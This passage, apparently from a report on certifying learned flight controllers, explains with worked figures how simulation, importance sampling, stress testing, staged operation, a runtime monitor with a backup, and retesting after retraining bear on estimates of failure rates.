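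They add that fast computers have made very long simulated tests practical. A simulator that completes 1,000 one-hour flights a second would simulate 3 billion hours in about 35 days. The main doubt is then about the simulator and the software that judges each result, rather than the number of flights. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits a hazard that would crash one real flight in 1,000. The probability of a crash on the next real flight is then at least one in 100,000, however many simulated flights went well.

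### Simulating rare failures

Rare-event simulation reduces the number of simulated flights needed by making dangerous conditions more common than in reality and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a severe gust occurs on one flight in 10,000, and the controller crashes in 1% of such gusts. The controller then crashes in a severe gust on one flight in a million, so an ordinary simulation would need about 100 million flights to produce 100 of these crashes. If testers put the gust into every flight, 10,000 flights produce about 100 crashes. They then divide the observed crash rate of 1% by 10,000 to get the rate of one in a million.

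The general formula, known as importance sampling, is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

where I_i is 1 if simulated flight i fails and 0 otherwise, f(x_i) is the real probability of that flight's conditions, and g(x_i) is their probability in the simulation. In the example, the ratio f/g is one in 10,000.

The method assumes that testers know the real probabilities. If severe gusts are ten times as common as they believe, the crashes caused by those gusts will be too. It also assumes that testers have chosen the right dangers to make more common. Crashes in calm air would not appear in this simulation, because every simulated flight has a gust.

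Adaptive stress testing can look for dangers that nobody suspected by training a second learned system to find the most probable sequence of disturbances that makes the controller fail. According to Baheri and colleagues, it can miss very sparse failures and tends to find failures similar to those it has already found. They propose searching widely in a crude, fast simulator and then checking the results in a slower, more realistic one. Their early results come from a simple grid world. Such a search helps developers correct a controller, but it does not give a failure rate unless somebody also works out how often each failure would occur.

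### Proof and staged operation

Formal verification does not depend on the number of test flights, but a proof holds only if its mathematical model matches the aircraft. Baheri and colleagues add that most aviation decision systems are intractable for these methods because the range of situations in flight is large and continuous. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend designing a system from the start so that engineers can verify it, with a small number of parts and simple interactions between them. A small monitor fits that advice much better than a large network.

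Proofs can also contain mistakes, and an engineer who finds a mistake in a proof learns nothing about the true failure rate. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often supposedly proven properties turned out to be false. An assessor could use such figures to decide how much a proof should raise confidence.

Operators can also begin where a failure would do little harm and use those flights as evidence for riskier ones. In the CAA's example, an operator starts at level II, flying over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours without losing control, the operator may get approval for level III and fly over areas with up to 5,000.

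Staged operation depends on the early flights resembling the later ones. The CAA requires the same operating conditions and a check that the more crowded area adds no new hazards, such as tall buildings that disturb the wind. An air force could build up hours over an empty sea in the same way, but those hours would provide little evidence about flying among hills under fire. People near the early flights are also exposed to risk before the evidence is complete, so someone has to decide that this is acceptable. Littlewood and Strigini suggest openly stating a looser requirement for the first period of service, so that the choice is a public judgement about risk and not an exaggerated technical claim.

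### Combining a controller with a monitor

Redundancy relies on several imperfect parts not all failing together, and Butler and Finelli explain why this needs evidence. If three programs each fail independently once in a million runs, a system that takes their majority vote fails about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of one program failed on the same runs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are difficult for every programmer to handle correctly. Critics that learn from the same simulator can share errors for a similar reason.

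A monitor with a backup is a different kind of redundancy, because it does another job from the learned controller and can use other sensors. Suppose the controller would leave its safe region on one flight in 1,000, and the monitor misses one such departure in 1,000. If every missed departure destroys the aircraft, losses by this route are

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \text{ per flight}$$

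Testing the complete system to show this would take about 3 million flights. Testing the parts separately would take about 3,000 flights without a departure and 3,000 independent departures without a miss. If each test gives 95% confidence, the confidence in the combined figure is at least 90%.

But departures are rare in normal flying. If one occurred in every 1,000 flights, collecting 3,000 would take 3 million flights, and there would be no saving. Testers therefore have to provoke departures, either by starting simulated flights near the edge of the safe region or by feeding bad commands to a real aircraft, as the pilot did in the Guardrails tests. The result is valid only if the provoked departures are as hard to detect as natural ones.

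The multiplication is correct when the second figure is the miss rate among *natural* departures. Suppose a tenth of these happen because a position sensor has frozen, and the monitor uses the same sensor. The monitor misses all of that tenth, so its miss rate is at least one in ten, and losses rise to at least one flight in 10,000. Tests that provoke departures while the sensor is working would not reveal this.

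Takeovers add other ways to lose the aircraft. Suppose the backup fails on one real takeover in 200, the monitor takes over needlessly on one flight in 100, and one needless takeover in 10,000 destroys the aircraft.

| Cause of loss | Calculation | Losses per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor misses a departure | 0.001 × 0.001 | About 1 |
| The backup fails after a detected departure | 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.005 | About 5 |
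| A needless takeover destroys the aircraft | 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.0001 | About 1 |

The total is about seven losses per million flights instead of one. A monitor that never missed a departure or took over needlessly would reduce it only to about five, while halving the backup's failure rate would reduce it to about four and a half. The third figure is the hardest to verify, because showing that fewer than one in 10,000 needless takeovers ends in a crash requires about 30,000 needless takeovers without a crash. Testing the backup requires about 600 real takeovers.

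### Evidence after retraining

All these tests apply to one version of the aircraft and its software. EASA requires the developer to freeze the drone's configuration before test flights begin. A later change can invalidate earlier flight hours, and in extreme cases the developer has to start again.

Even a small correction to conventional software can make it worse. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do, and that running the program for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix. Retraining is harder to assess because it can change a network's behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for retraining. In Jiang and Yang's experiment, the PPO controller landed safely 94% of the time after 7 million training steps and 87% after 8 million. Chance could explain a gap of that size in 100 landings, but a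 developer could not safely have assumed that the first result applied to the later version.

Frequent updates can make full retesting impractical. Ten aircraft that each fly ten hours a day need 30 days to complete 3,000 hours. If the developer retrains the controller every month, a new version replaces the old one just as its test ends.

Some evidence from an old version of the controller still applies to a new one. Test flights that exposed the old version's failures are good tests for the new one. Records of the engine, airframe and radio link remain valid if those parts and the demands on them are the same. A proof about the monitor and backup still holds if neither they nor the aircraft has changed. The monitor's measured miss rate is less reliable, because the new controller may leave the safe region in ways the old one never did.

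Developers could also give old flights partial credit. If the previous version made 3,000 flights without a failure and they count each as half a flight by the new version, they need about 1,500 new flights. If they count each as nine-tenths, they need only 300, but a new version that fails once in 1,000 flights would still have a 74% chance of passing. No formula determines the right credit. Comparing the two versions' commands in the same recorded situations would help, because it would show where they differ and where to concentrate the new flights.

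A developer's record with other controllers gives weaker support. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded all n times it was used, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successful controllers, the ninth would still have a 10% chance of falling short.

A changing enemy can make evidence out of date even if the software stays the same. Suppose a controller has flown 3,000 sorties without a failure, and the enemy then introduces a decoy that appears on a tenth of sorties. The old flights still cover the other nine-tenths. Thirty clean sorties against the decoy would put an upper limit of only about 10% on the failure rate when it appears, so the decoy could still cause a failure on one sortie in 100 overall, ten times the limit the old flights established. With 299 clean sorties against the decoy,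 that upper limit falls to 1%, and the decoy adds at most one failure in 1,000 sorties overall. But an enemy who sees that the decoy sometimes works can use it every time, which would raise the limit for the whole operation to one failure in 100.
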